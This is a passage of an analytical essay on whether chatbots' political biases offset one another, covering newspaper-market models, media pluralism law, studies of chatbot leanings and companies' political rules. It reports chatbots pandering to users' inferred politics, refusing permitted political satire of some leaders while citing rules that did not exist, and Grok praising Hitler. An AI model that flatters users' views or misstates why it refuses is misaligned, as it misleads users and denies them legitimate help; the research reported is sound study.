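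In 1919 the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a group that had distributed leaflets against American intervention in Russia. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that the best test of an idea's truth is whether it wins acceptance "in the competition of the market". Others later called this the marketplace of ideas, as Zhang (2024) notes in *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas*. In 1945 the Court held that the public's welfare depends on information from "diverse and antagonistic sources". Zhang points out that this tradition requires information to be varied as well as plentiful, because information that all points the same way creates no competition.

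The American newspaper market was once close to the one LeCun describes. In 1870 almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised a link to a party, according to Hall's history in Free Systems. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe how such papers covered the Crédit Mobilier scandal of the 1870s, which involved bribes to mainly Republican congressmen. Democratic and independent papers reported more of the key facts, while Republican papers dismissed the story as slander. Many people in large cities read more than one paper and could piece the facts together. Eventually the Republican papers reported as many of the facts as the others, presumably because their editors feared losing readers' trust. Rivalry corrected the error, but in the first weeks people who read only a Republican paper were much less likely to learn what had happened.

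From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Frequencies were scarce, so regulators could not rely on the market to give listeners the other side. Critics complained that stations avoided controversy for fear of having to give everyone airtime. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the doctrine in 1987, arguing in part that Americans now had a huge choice of news sources. The rule and its repeal relied on much the same principle, that a source should be balanced if its audience has few alternatives.

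European media law distinguishes between *internal pluralism*, where each broadcaster presents all significant views, and *external pluralism*, where each outlet may lean but views vary across outlets. In 1981 Germany's Constitutional Court let lawmakers organise private broadcasting on either principle. In 1986 it accepted looser standards of balance for private stations as long as public broadcasters offered everyone a full range of views. Britain requires broadcasters to report news impartially but lets newspapers campaign.

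The offsetting argument is a case for external pluralism among chatbots. The German and British media systems support it less than they appear to, because people in both countries who distrust partisan outlets can turn to a broadcaster that is legally required to be balanced.

### Five premises

The offsetting argument depends on five premises:

- **Chatbots lean in different directions.** If they all lean left, switching changes only how far left the answers are, and conservative arguments get a weak hearing everywhere.
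- **Users can see the leanings.** Otherwise they don't know what their chatbot leaves out or which rival would supply it.
- **Users compare chatbots or switch between them.** If each person relies on one, the opposite bias reaches only other people.
- **New companies can enter the market.** If they can't, a viewpoint that existing providers neglect stays neglected.
- **No single bias does serious harm alone.** If someone votes on the strength of one slanted answer, a better answer from a rival the next day comes too late.

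Newspapers meet the second premise better than chatbots do. Anyone can buy a rival paper and see what its regular readers see. Timoneda points out that a user who gets a balanced answer from an AI system cannot know that another user got a partisan one. Someone who tries three chatbots therefore sees only how each responds to her, which may differ from how it responds to others. Fisher and colleagues warn that people who do compare chatbots may find the contradictions confusing.

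The high cost of training a model makes the fourth premise doubtful. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* gives political bias as one reason to worry about having so few providers, since their policies affect billions of people. LeCun proposes letting newcomers adapt an existing model, which costs far less than training one from scratch. But chatbots adapted from the same model may all keep some of its political leaning.

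Hall notes that AI increasingly acts on people's behalf, which makes the last premise less likely to hold. If an AI agent chooses which political news to put in a daily summary, the user may never see an answer to compare with a rival's.

### Variety on one side

Fisher and colleagues call the ideal "neutrality through diversity". They acknowledge that the market had not achieved it when they wrote in 2025, because most models leaned liberal. Their formal condition is:

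Var({M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)}) > k

Here Mᵢ(x) is chatbot *i*'s answer to request x, and k is the minimum amount of variety, which someone has to choose. A market in which every chatbot leans the same way can pass this test.

Suppose negative numbers mean a lean to the left, positive numbers a lean to the right, and 0 is neutral. Three chatbots at −1, −3 and −5 have an average of −3 and a variance of 2.67. Three others at −1, 0 and +1 have an average of 0 and a variance of 0.67. If the minimum variance were set between those two values, the first group would pass, even though all three chatbots lean left, and the second would fail. Raising the minimum doesn't help, because moving every chatbot the same distance left or right leaves the variance unchanged. The condition needs a second part, such as a requirement that the leanings fall on both sides of neutral.

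Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) avoid this flaw in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* by assuming that some weighted average of the providers' interests, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's own. Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems from rival drug companies. Each system favours good treatment but also prefers its own company's drugs. If all the companies take part, these preferences cancel out, and the average matches what the doctor wants.

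On a left–right line, the condition means that the user's position must lie between the leftmost and rightmost chatbots. The group at −1, −3 and −5 covers only the range from −5 to −1, which excludes a user who wants a neutral answer.

Under this condition, Collina and colleagues prove that competition can serve a user about as well as a provider that fully shares her interests. This can hold even if she uses only one chatbot, provided she first evaluates them all and chooses the one that serves her best, because providers then have to compete to be useful to her. Few people could test every chatbot that thoroughly, so the result still depends on users being able to see and compare what chatbots do.

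### An average that nobody receives

Even chatbots on both sides of neutral may leave the public with slanted answers, because some have many more users than others. Consider a market with three:

| Chatbot | Leaning | Share of users | Leaning × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 60% | −1.2 |
| B | −1 | 30% | −0.3 |
| C | +3 | 10% | +0.3 |

The plain average of the leanings is 0, so the market looks balanced if each chatbot counts equally. The user-weighted average is −1.2, because A and B have nine times as many users as C. No one who relies on a single chatbot gets a neutral answer. A person who consults all three and weighs them equally gets an average leaning of 0, but one who consults only the two most popular gets −1.5.

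Balancing the user-weighted average would not solve the problem. If B closed and all its users joined C, A would have 60% of the market and C would have 40%. The weighted average would then be 0, but the average distance between a user's chatbot and neutral would grow from 1.8 points to 2.4, so people would receive more slanted answers on average.

### Errors that chatbots share

Consulting several chatbots helps most when they make different mistakes. If one exaggerates the cost of a policy and another understates it, the average will probably be closer to the truth than either. If both rely on the same faulty estimate, the average will be just as wrong.

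The variance of an average shows how much difference this makes. Suppose n chatbots make errors that are zero on average, each with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Then:

variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points (σ² = 4) and are independent (ρ = 0), averaging five chatbots reduces the standard deviation to 0.89. If ρ is 0.7 instead, averaging five reduces it only to 1.74, and averaging a hundred only to 1.68. Averaging does not reduce a constant lean that all the chatbots share, so if every chatbot leans −2, the average is −2 however many there are.

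Gentzkow and Shapiro make the same point about newspapers. A new source helps if it brings new information, but not if it reprints the same agency report. Chatbot developers train their models on much the same web text, and the datasets that Ceron and colleagues compared contained very similar political stances. This does not show that the models' errors are equally similar.

Counting companies is therefore a poor way to measure variety. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that a single newspaper can gather and summarise evidence from many independent sources, and a single chatbot can do the same. Zhang recommends that developers train each model to give competing viewpoints with good reasons for them. This brings the marketplace of ideas inside one chatbot, so users don't have to consult several.

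### What competition can correct

A statistical average leaves out how companies respond to one another. Gentzkow and Shapiro think competition usually works against supply-side bias, which comes from owners, journalists or governments that want to influence the public. They illustrate this with a simplified version of a model by Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat. A government wants to suppress a damaging story that N newspapers have. If all the others stay silent, a paper that publishes earns the full revenue from the story, R. The government must therefore pay each paper at least R, which is worthwhile only if suppressing the story is worth at least N × R. If suppression is worth 35 to the government and the story would earn 10, it can buy off three papers but not four.

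The same arithmetic applies to a government that offers chatbot companies contracts in return for keeping quiet. Threats can be cheaper than bribes, because if a punishment is so severe that no company risks it, the government can silence any number of companies and may never have to carry it out.

Besley and Prat's result is a good reason to want several independent providers, but none of them has to be politically biased, because the newspapers in the model all have the same goal, revenue.

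*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models news sources that can misreport facts but lose something when they do. In this model, adding a source with the opposite bias helps the audience if that source loses enough by misreporting. A chatbot company might meet this condition if it loses customers whenever a rival exposes one of its falsehoods, but it might not if its customers enjoy the falsehood. Sanesi and Vaccari add that competition can improve people's decisions without benefiting society overall.

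Competition can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which studies models that compete for audiences, warns that companies have clear incentives to optimise AI for competitive markets. Companies have some guardrails against catastrophic outcomes, but no comparable limits on optimising models to attract attention on social media.

### A model of the news market

Competition works less well if the audience itself wants bias. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, built a model to examine this possibility. Newspapers receive some data, d, and publish a report, n, which may differ from the data by a slant, s. Readers dislike slant, but they also dislike news that conflicts with their belief, b. In slightly simplified notation, a reader who pays price P gets this much satisfaction:

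U = u − a·s² − c·(n − b)² − P

The constant u is the basic value of reading the news, a measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and c measures how much she dislikes unwelcome news. If c is zero, readers want only information and papers don't slant. Otherwise, the report that a reader likes best is a compromise between the data and her belief:

n = (a·d + c·b)/(a + c)

Suppose a and c are both 1, the data are neutral (d = 0), and every reader holds the same belief (b = 2). A monopoly newspaper then reports 1. When a rival enters, both papers report 1 and the price falls, so readers get the same slant for less money.

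Now suppose that beliefs are spread evenly between −1 and +1. As long as opinions are not too far apart, a monopoly newspaper appeals to the middle and reports 0, while two competing papers report −0.75 and +0.75. Even the most extreme readers would prefer −0.5 and +0.5, so both papers are more slanted than any of their readers want. The papers move this far apart to avoid a price war, because readers switch to the cheaper paper more readily when the two are alike.

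Mullainathan and Shleifer also consider a "conscientious reader" who reads both newspapers. In their model, newspapers slant by leaving facts out, never by inventing them. A left-wing and a right-wing paper each omit facts that help the other side, so someone who reads both gets all the facts. If both papers slant left, the more slanted one contains nothing that the other lacks. By this rule, a person who consulted the chatbots at −1, −3 and −5 would end up at −1, which is closer to neutral than their average of −3 but still on the left.

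The model therefore supports the offsetting argument for people who consult both sides and undermines it for everyone else. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that variety in readers' beliefs matters more for accuracy than competition does. Even someone who reads both sides learns little about questions that neither side raises. In Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News*, Mullainathan says that hardly anyone in America asked whether US actions had led to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so a person could follow liberal and conservative media "and still not get all the facts".

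Historical research supports the assumption that readers influence slant. *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2014) found that American households in the early twentieth century preferred like-minded newspapers, and that newspapers used their politics to stand out from competitors. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which newspapers' slant followed readers' preferences and ownership explained little of it. The 2026 paper suggests that differing incentives across language markets may also contribute to the political differences between a model's answers in those languages. LeCun similarly attributes the caution of big companies' chatbots to the need to avoid offending customers, not to the politics of their staff.

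The newspapers in the model compete on price, whereas many people use chatbots free of charge, so chatbot companies have less reason to move apart politically to avoid a price war. In the model, a paper that moves towards its rival gains readers, and without price competition this would draw both papers towards the middle. The prediction of extreme slant may therefore not apply to free chatbots.

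The other difference is that a newspaper prints the same edition for everyone, while a chatbot can slant each answer to suit the user. If competing chatbots all do this, a conscientious user who consults several will find her own views in all of them.

### When audiences choose sides

People may prefer chatbots that share their politics, as newspaper readers did. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use, with payment for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred earlier, but they may have thought that model was better, so the figure doesn't measure political loyalty alone.

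The researchers then tested whether such audiences could change the models. They took pairs of identical models and trained one copy on simulated feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on simulated feedback from a 90% Republican audience. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies chose different answers 12.1% of the time for Mistral-7B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 40.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every training run, the average difference was in the expected political direction.

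In a simulation with 5,000 users and four chatbots, small initial differences between the chatbots could grow because each one attracted like-minded users and learned from them. Giving every chatbot the same pooled feedback suppressed this growth. In a separate experiment with two copies of a smaller Qwen model, pooling reduced disagreement between the copies from 31.9% to 3.8%.

Törnberg and colleagues describe the 90–10 split as a stress test, not an estimate of today's market. The feedback was artificial, and companies can balance the feedback they collect. Still, the study reveals a conflict between two premises of the offsetting argument, because the process that pushes chatbots in opposite directions also separates their users. The more the leanings differ, the fewer people may hear both sides. Gentzkow and Shapiro compare a divided news audience to a jury in which half the members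 hear only the prosecution and the other half only the defence.

### Does a rival's bias excuse one's own?

Even if all five premises were true, a provider would still have to explain why a rival's opposite bias made its own acceptable, and the answer depends on who is harmed. If one company emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and another removes a tonne, the climate is no worse off, because only the total matters. But when a factory poisons a river, the people downstream still have poisoned water even if another company cleans up a different river.

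Political bias can harm both society as a whole and individual users. If one chatbot pushes public opinion to the left, an equal push to the right from another could cancel the effect. But a chatbot that gives a conservative student a weaker essay than a progressive one treats that student unfairly. A rival that gives progressives weaker essays doesn't help her, and it treats a second group unfairly. Balance across society therefore doesn't mean that each user is treated fairly. In the market where A had 60% of users and C had 40%, the biases balanced overall, but everyone who relied on one chatbot was still treated unfairly.

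The excuse also depends on events outside a provider's control. If C left the original three-chatbot market and its users stopped using chatbots, the weighted average would move from −1.2 to about −1.7. A's bias would become harder to excuse even though A hadn't changed. A provider that took the offsetting argument seriously would have to track its rivals' leanings and user numbers, and reduce its own chatbot's bias whenever opposing chatbots lost users or became less biased.

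A defender might reply that bias is acceptable when it is disclosed. A conservative magazine wrongs nobody by being conservative, even if no progressive magazine exists, and the same could be true of a chatbot whose provider says plainly that it is conservative. But this argument relies on free speech and the user's informed choice, so it doesn't require another chatbot to have the opposite bias. Rivals matter because they give dissatisfied users an alternative, and a neutral rival would do that at least as well as one biased the other way.

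A provider that is free to build a biased chatbot still should not deceive its users. Lawyers may argue one side of a case because the court knows whom they represent and hears from both sides, but they still must not lie. A company that advertises a neutral chatbot and knowingly gives it a slant misleads the people who trust the description, and it misleads them just as much if a competitor is deceiving its own users in the opposite direction.

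## Whether today's chatbots offset one another

A rival's opposite bias may not excuse a provider's own, but the public could still learn more from chatbots that disagree than from chatbots that all lean the same way. Most of today's American chatbots lean left in their default answers, although Gemini usually gave both sides in Schaul's test for The Washington Post. An offset therefore requires right-leaning chatbots that enough people use.

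### Chatbots built for conservatives

Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search are chatbots from social networks that cater to American conservatives. In 2025 researchers tested both alongside ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports the results. The researchers gave each chatbot the Political Compass Test and a shorter Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types. They asked every question three times, in a new chat each time, and scored the most common answer.

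Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question, and Pew's quiz put it in the furthest-right category, "faith and flag conservative". Asked in the quiz to rate each party out of 100, Arya gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined. But Arya gave differing answers to 42.5% of the questions, so a liberal who consulted it for the conservative view could get a different view on each visit. It also garbled some of the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly".

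Truth Search scored left of centre on both quizzes, although its owner and citations would lead people to expect conservative answers. It relies on Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the only substantial difference the researchers could find between the two was in their sources. Truth Search cited the same few conservative outlets throughout, often for articles that had little to do with the question. When asked about public money for broadcasters, for example, it cited one article on that subject and others about Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party.

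New companies can therefore enter the market by adapting someone else's model, as LeCun proposed, but the adapted model may retain the original's political bias. Quiz answers don't reliably predict everyday answers, so these results don't show how either chatbot would explain the death penalty. Still, Arya's quiz answers were so one-sided that it probably leans right in ordinary use too.

### Grok's changing politics

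xAI's Grok is a more plausible counterweight, because it is a mainstream chatbot and its owner, Elon Musk, wants it to reflect his views. In July 2025 a user of X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day he released a version that answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", as Brookings recounts. The New York Times compared the versions of Grok released that May and July, and found that answers to more than half of its questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy.

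Other tests were less consistent. When Brookings tested Grok, it had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass Test since earlier research, but it still scored as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. Americans surveyed about models from late summer 2025 saw Grok as the most left-leaning. By May 2026, liberals and conservatives approved almost equally of the default answers that Stray and colleagues tested.

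The best evidence for an offset comes from a 2026 analysis by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, excerpted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He found that Grok steered conversations about policy towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. All four drew people away from the extremes. A critic in UnHerd called the analysis "at best, questionable" and objected to the description of Grok as centre-right. Even if Burn-Murdoch was right, three of the four chatbots steered conversations in the same direction.

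Providers that lean left can't count on Grok to balance them, because Musk could change its answers in either direction. He changed one overnight because he disliked it. Users also can't assume that Grok leans the way it did a few months ago.

### The Swedish and Danish elections

American quizzes and surveys may miss variety that matters elsewhere. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in Swedish shortly before Sweden's September 2026 election. The researchers took 97 policy proposals from three popular voting-advice websites and added ten of their own. They paired each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts, and worded each request three ways (neutral, in favour and against). This produced 24,717 requests per model, or 148,302 in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each text from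 +2 (arguments only for the proposal) to −2 (arguments only against it).

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral responded similarly to the neutral requests. GPT was more cautious. For 77 of the 107 proposals, at least half of its texts were balanced or ambivalent. Grok differed most from the others, particularly on migration, crime and gender. The table gives average ratings for five proposals on these subjects.

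| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

Grok took the more conservative position each time, but it took the opposite side from the other models only on the third legal gender. The other models also leaned towards supporting the last three proposals, all of which conservatives are more likely to favour. Grok therefore mostly didn't offset the other models, because it gave a stronger version of their arguments instead of opposing ones.

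The wording of the requests probably explains some of that support. A "neutral" request could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites arguments in favour. No model opposed any proposal in half or more of its neutral responses, and the five models other than Grok on average supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of an existing gender reform. Grok also seemed especially willing to go along with a proposal, since on 50 of the proposals its texts were mostly one-sided support. That willingness can't explain its opposition to a third legal gender, so its conservative tendency is probably real. Human checks of Gemini's ratings were not yet finished.

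Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, though Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates. Grok was further from the Left Party and closer to the nationalist Sweden Democrats than the other models were. None of the differences in a model's distance from the parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes Bruinsma as saying that the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics without supporting any party.

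These distances are weaker evidence about party politics than they appear, because they mostly reflect how much milder the chatbots' texts are than the parties' positions. The researchers coded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a chatbot that scored 0 on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All 48 reported distances are in that range, from 1.45 to 1.92.

A Swedish user who knows to ask for the opposing case can usually get it from the same chatbot. When a request explicitly called for arguments against a proposal, the models complied at least 97% of the time on average. They complied with requests for arguments in favour between 83% and 93% of the time.

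A Danish test from February and March 2026 found less variety in the direction of bias, though the models it lists do not include Grok. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots all placed themselves at the centre or to its left. The researchers also created fictitious voters from real candidates' questionnaire answers and asked the models which party each should vote for. The models disproportionately recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

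Even if those three favoured parties balance one another on a left–right average, chatbots can still leave whole parties out, which matters more in Denmark than in a country with two main parties. A conservative voter whose best match is Venstre gains nothing when a chatbot sends a socialist to the Red–Green Alliance. Voting advice also makes it harder to assume that no single bias does serious harm, because a rival chatbot's correction may come after the vote.

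### Chatbots from other countries

Chinese companies make several of the leading models, but the Chinese models in one study leaned the same way as the American ones. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) compared eight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM, on 28 disputed questions. It measured which arguments an answer included, which ones survived when the answer had to be short, and how many words each received. By all three measures, every model, including Grok 4, leaned towards personal liberty on social questions and to the left on economic ones. The economic result is less certain than the social one because only nine questions had a clear economic dimension.

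Chinese models differ more on subjects that matter to the Chinese state, but the difference is often that they say less, and a chatbot that won't discuss a subject can't correct a rival's bias on it. *POW* told older models to adopt extreme political roles and estimated how much of the range of political positions each would express. DeepSeek's R1 covered about 1% of the range, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67%.

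State influence can also reach models made in other countries. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state-controlled media enters AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. A user who switches from DeepSeek to an American chatbot may therefore not completely escape Beijing's influence.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found a related pattern in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). It asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, in English, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five places that enforce laws against political criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14% of requests about five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the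 United States).

Claude, for example, would make a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026). The Board sent its requests from Australia, where no such laws applied. The Board could not tell whether the gap came from training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. It tested the underlying models without the instructions that companies add to their apps, so ordinary users may see a different gap.

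A conservative chatbot wouldn't offset a liberal one's reluctance to criticise repressive governments, because that reluctance isn't a left-right bias. A Thai exile who wants a flyer criticising the monarchy needs a chatbot that will write it, and one that refuses to criticise Trump wouldn't help her. Switching providers might help, because the Board tested xAI's Grok 4 Fast but didn't list xAI among the companies whose models were less willing to criticise repressive governments.

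A user refused by one chatbot may not realise that another would help. Some models' refusals cited a general rule against criticising named leaders, but the same models produced criticism of Trump or King Charles on request. The Oversight Board found no sign that such rules existed. A user who believed the explanation would have little reason to try another chatbot, so such refusals undermine the premise that users can see what their chatbot leaves out.

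### Changing the language or the chatbot

Someone who speaks two languages may find more variety by switching languages than by switching chatbots. After allowing for random variation, Amayuelas and colleagues found that changing the language shifted "neutral" writing by an average of 0.284 units on their scale between the two sides, and changing the model shifted it by 0.085.

Most people can't check an English answer about immigration by asking again in Greek, and few would think to. The finding is discouraging for people who use only one language, because the models share much of the pattern. The average of ten models' results predicted the eleventh's across languages and topics with a correlation of 0.61. The study used a single set of translations, which may have exaggerated the similarity.

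The models also tended to be uneven on the same topics. On most topics, more than 82% of the paired arguments for and against a policy were even-handed, but only 60% to 75% were on gender, immigration and climate change. Uneven pairs favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side, and all 11 models leaned this way. On those three topics, the supporting side defended gender policies, migration or environmental policies. Someone who wanted the case against them would often get weaker help, whichever model she chose.

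Some of that gap may come from the broad wording of the requests. Arguing for "environmental policies" in general is easier than arguing against them, and few conservatives oppose them all. A fairer comparison would use specific proposals, such as a carbon tax. Even so, the premise that chatbots lean in different directions looks weakest on these subjects, which are among the most divisive in many democracies.

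### Why chatbots resemble one another

The most obvious cause is shared training text. If an argument is rare or badly made in that text, every model has less chance to learn it.

Chatbots may also resemble one another because their later training is similar. Companies reward answers that people find helpful and inoffensive, which discourages strong opinions whatever a model learned earlier. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish study's researchers, says in the Chalmers University of Technology release that most companies seem to want fairly neutral texts. She sees Grok as the exception.

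Models also learn from one another, because developers can train a new model on an older one's answers. This method, called distillation, costs much less than collecting answers from people. In January 2025, DeepSeek released small models made by training versions of Qwen and Llama on answers from its R1 model. The new model can pick up the older one's choice of arguments along with its skills. Developers may also do this by accident, because chatbots' answers now appear all over the web and end up in the text used to train later models.

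It is hard to say how much each cause contributes. Amayuelas and colleagues could not trace the patterns they found to particular text because they had no access to the models' training data.

In the Swedish results, the correlation between two models' positions across the 107 proposals averaged about 0.77. If their errors were correlated just as strongly, averaging all six models would reduce the typical error by only about 10%, compared with 59% if the errors were independent. This is a rough illustration, because models can also agree when they are right or when the wording of a request leads them to the same answer.

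Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models were strikingly liberal compared with American voters, but that different models took strongly partisan positions on different issues. Two chatbots' biases might therefore offset each other on gun control but match on abortion. For the offsetting argument to work, biases have to offset each other on each issue, because a balanced answer about guns doesn't correct a slanted one about abortion.

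### What a user sees when she compares

Comparing chatbots works only if each one shows its usual leaning to the person comparing them. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) suggests that many do not. The study tested six models with 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. Without information about the user, the models gave answers closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the user first said she was a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%.

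The six models differed by only seven percentage points, but one sentence identifying the user as conservative shifted each model's answers by at least 27. A conservative who mentioned her politics and then tried several chatbots could conclude that they all leaned right. When the user claimed to be progressive, the answers barely changed. Perhaps the models already treat an unknown user as liberal, in which case some of the left-wing lean in other tests is sycophancy.

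This can happen even when users don't declare their politics. In *AI Pandering*, researchers had AI-simulated users with different political outlooks discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with chatbots, without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's original view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, depending on the user. Real people may give fewer clues about their politics than simulated users, but someone who has used the same chatbot for months has probably given many.

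If chatbots adapt this much to their users, the leanings that testers measure only partly determine the answers people get. ChatGPT and Grok would then offset each other least for politically committed users, who signal their views most clearly and most need to hear opposing ones.

### Whether people choose their own side

*AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* mentions a survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, which found that one in five Americans asks ChatGPT about politics. ChatGPT ranks most left-leaning of the big American chatbots on most tests, so offsetting it would take a similar number of people using a chatbot that leans about as far to the right. Arya, which belongs to a small social network, is unlikely to attract that many users. Grok could attract many more than Arya, but its lean is weaker and less stable.

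People tend to choose chatbots that match their politics when the match is obvious. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) offered participants a choice between two fact-checking chatbots, one designed to lean left and one to lean right. Most participants perceived these leanings correctly. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Conservatives were therefore more likely than liberals to choose the other side's chatbot.

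These choices are a problem for the argument that disclosure would help chatbots' biases offset one another. Users need to know a chatbot's leaning to seek out one that leans differently, but many use that information to avoid such chatbots. The experiment can't show how often people would do the same with ChatGPT and Claude, which have weaker leanings and which people choose for many other reasons, such as price and coding ability.

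Sorting was weaker in the experiment with real AI systems that Törnberg and colleagues draw on. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one, so political sorting was far from complete. The researchers' estimates imply that participants returned to a system they had already preferred about 65% of the time when the labels were neutral and 77% when they showed the systems' real names. Familiar brands seem to discourage switching.

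The experiment showed participants answers from competing systems, so it provides little evidence of how often they would look for a second answer themselves. Heavier use of AI by one party also doesn't settle whether chatbots offset one another. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026, but differences in education account for most of that gap, and the figures don't show which chatbots people used.

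### Could sorting divide what people know?

If Democrats and Republicans used different chatbots, they might rely on different accounts of the same events. Training each chatbot on feedback from its own users could make this worse, and Törnberg and colleagues found that such feedback can spread a leaning to new subjects. When they left one policy area, such as economics, out of the training questions, the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies of a small Qwen model still gave different answers to about 40% of questions in that area. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other two models they tested.

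How much the copies disagreed depended heavily on the strength of the training. With lighter training, the two copies of Qwen disagreed on only 3.1% of new questions that divide the parties, and the two copies of Mistral on 3.8%. In the simulated market, whether realistic levels of sorting drove chatbots apart depended on how clearly users noticed political differences between them. Chatbots that moved apart nearly always kept their original order, so a small early lean could decide which audience each one ended up serving.

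None of the experiments discussed here followed the whole process in real products. Törnberg and colleagues did not test whether people notice the differences that partisan feedback creates or would switch chatbots because of them. It is therefore too early to call fragmentation a trend, though it is a risk that companies can influence.

A company can reduce the risk among its own models by pooling feedback from all its users. To reduce it across the industry, rivals would have to cooperate, perhaps through shared test questions or independent audits, and someone would have to decide whose preferences count towards the common standard.

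## Who may set the target: company rules and government requirements

Each AI company currently writes its own rules for how its chatbot answers political questions. Since July 2025, the US government has also set conditions for the language models it buys, and a few companies have asked members of the public what the rules should be.

### What the companies' rules ask for

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who also serve people across political divides. It asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral words rather than loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If asked for its own view, Claude may politely decline to give it. This reticence applies to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the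 evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly rather than offer false balance, even if some people won't like it.

To keep ChatGPT from steering people, OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, forbids it to pursue an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis or refusing to discuss controversial subjects. By default, ChatGPT should describe the significant views on a disputed question and give the strongest arguments for each, but the attention each view gets should depend on how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. This prevents false balance on vaccines, but a literal reading would also give supporters of the death penalty more space than opponents, because more Americans support it than oppose it.

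Under Google's published approach, the Gemini app should present several viewpoints neutrally on subjects where no consensus exists, unless the user wants a particular one. It should also correct plain falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked. Google has been more willing than its rivals to have its chatbot withhold answers. In 2024 it made Gemini decline many questions about elections, citing caution.

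In its main statement on political bias, released with its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Meta acknowledged that leading models had leaned left. It blamed the text available on the internet and set a goal that Llama should be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Four months later, it took on the conservative activist Robby Starbuck as an adviser on political bias as part of a legal settlement. He had sued Meta because its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

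xAI's rules have changed most often. The company has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025. In early July that year, the prompt told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI deleted the second instruction. Later that month users noticed that a new version looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering political questions. xAI then told it to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

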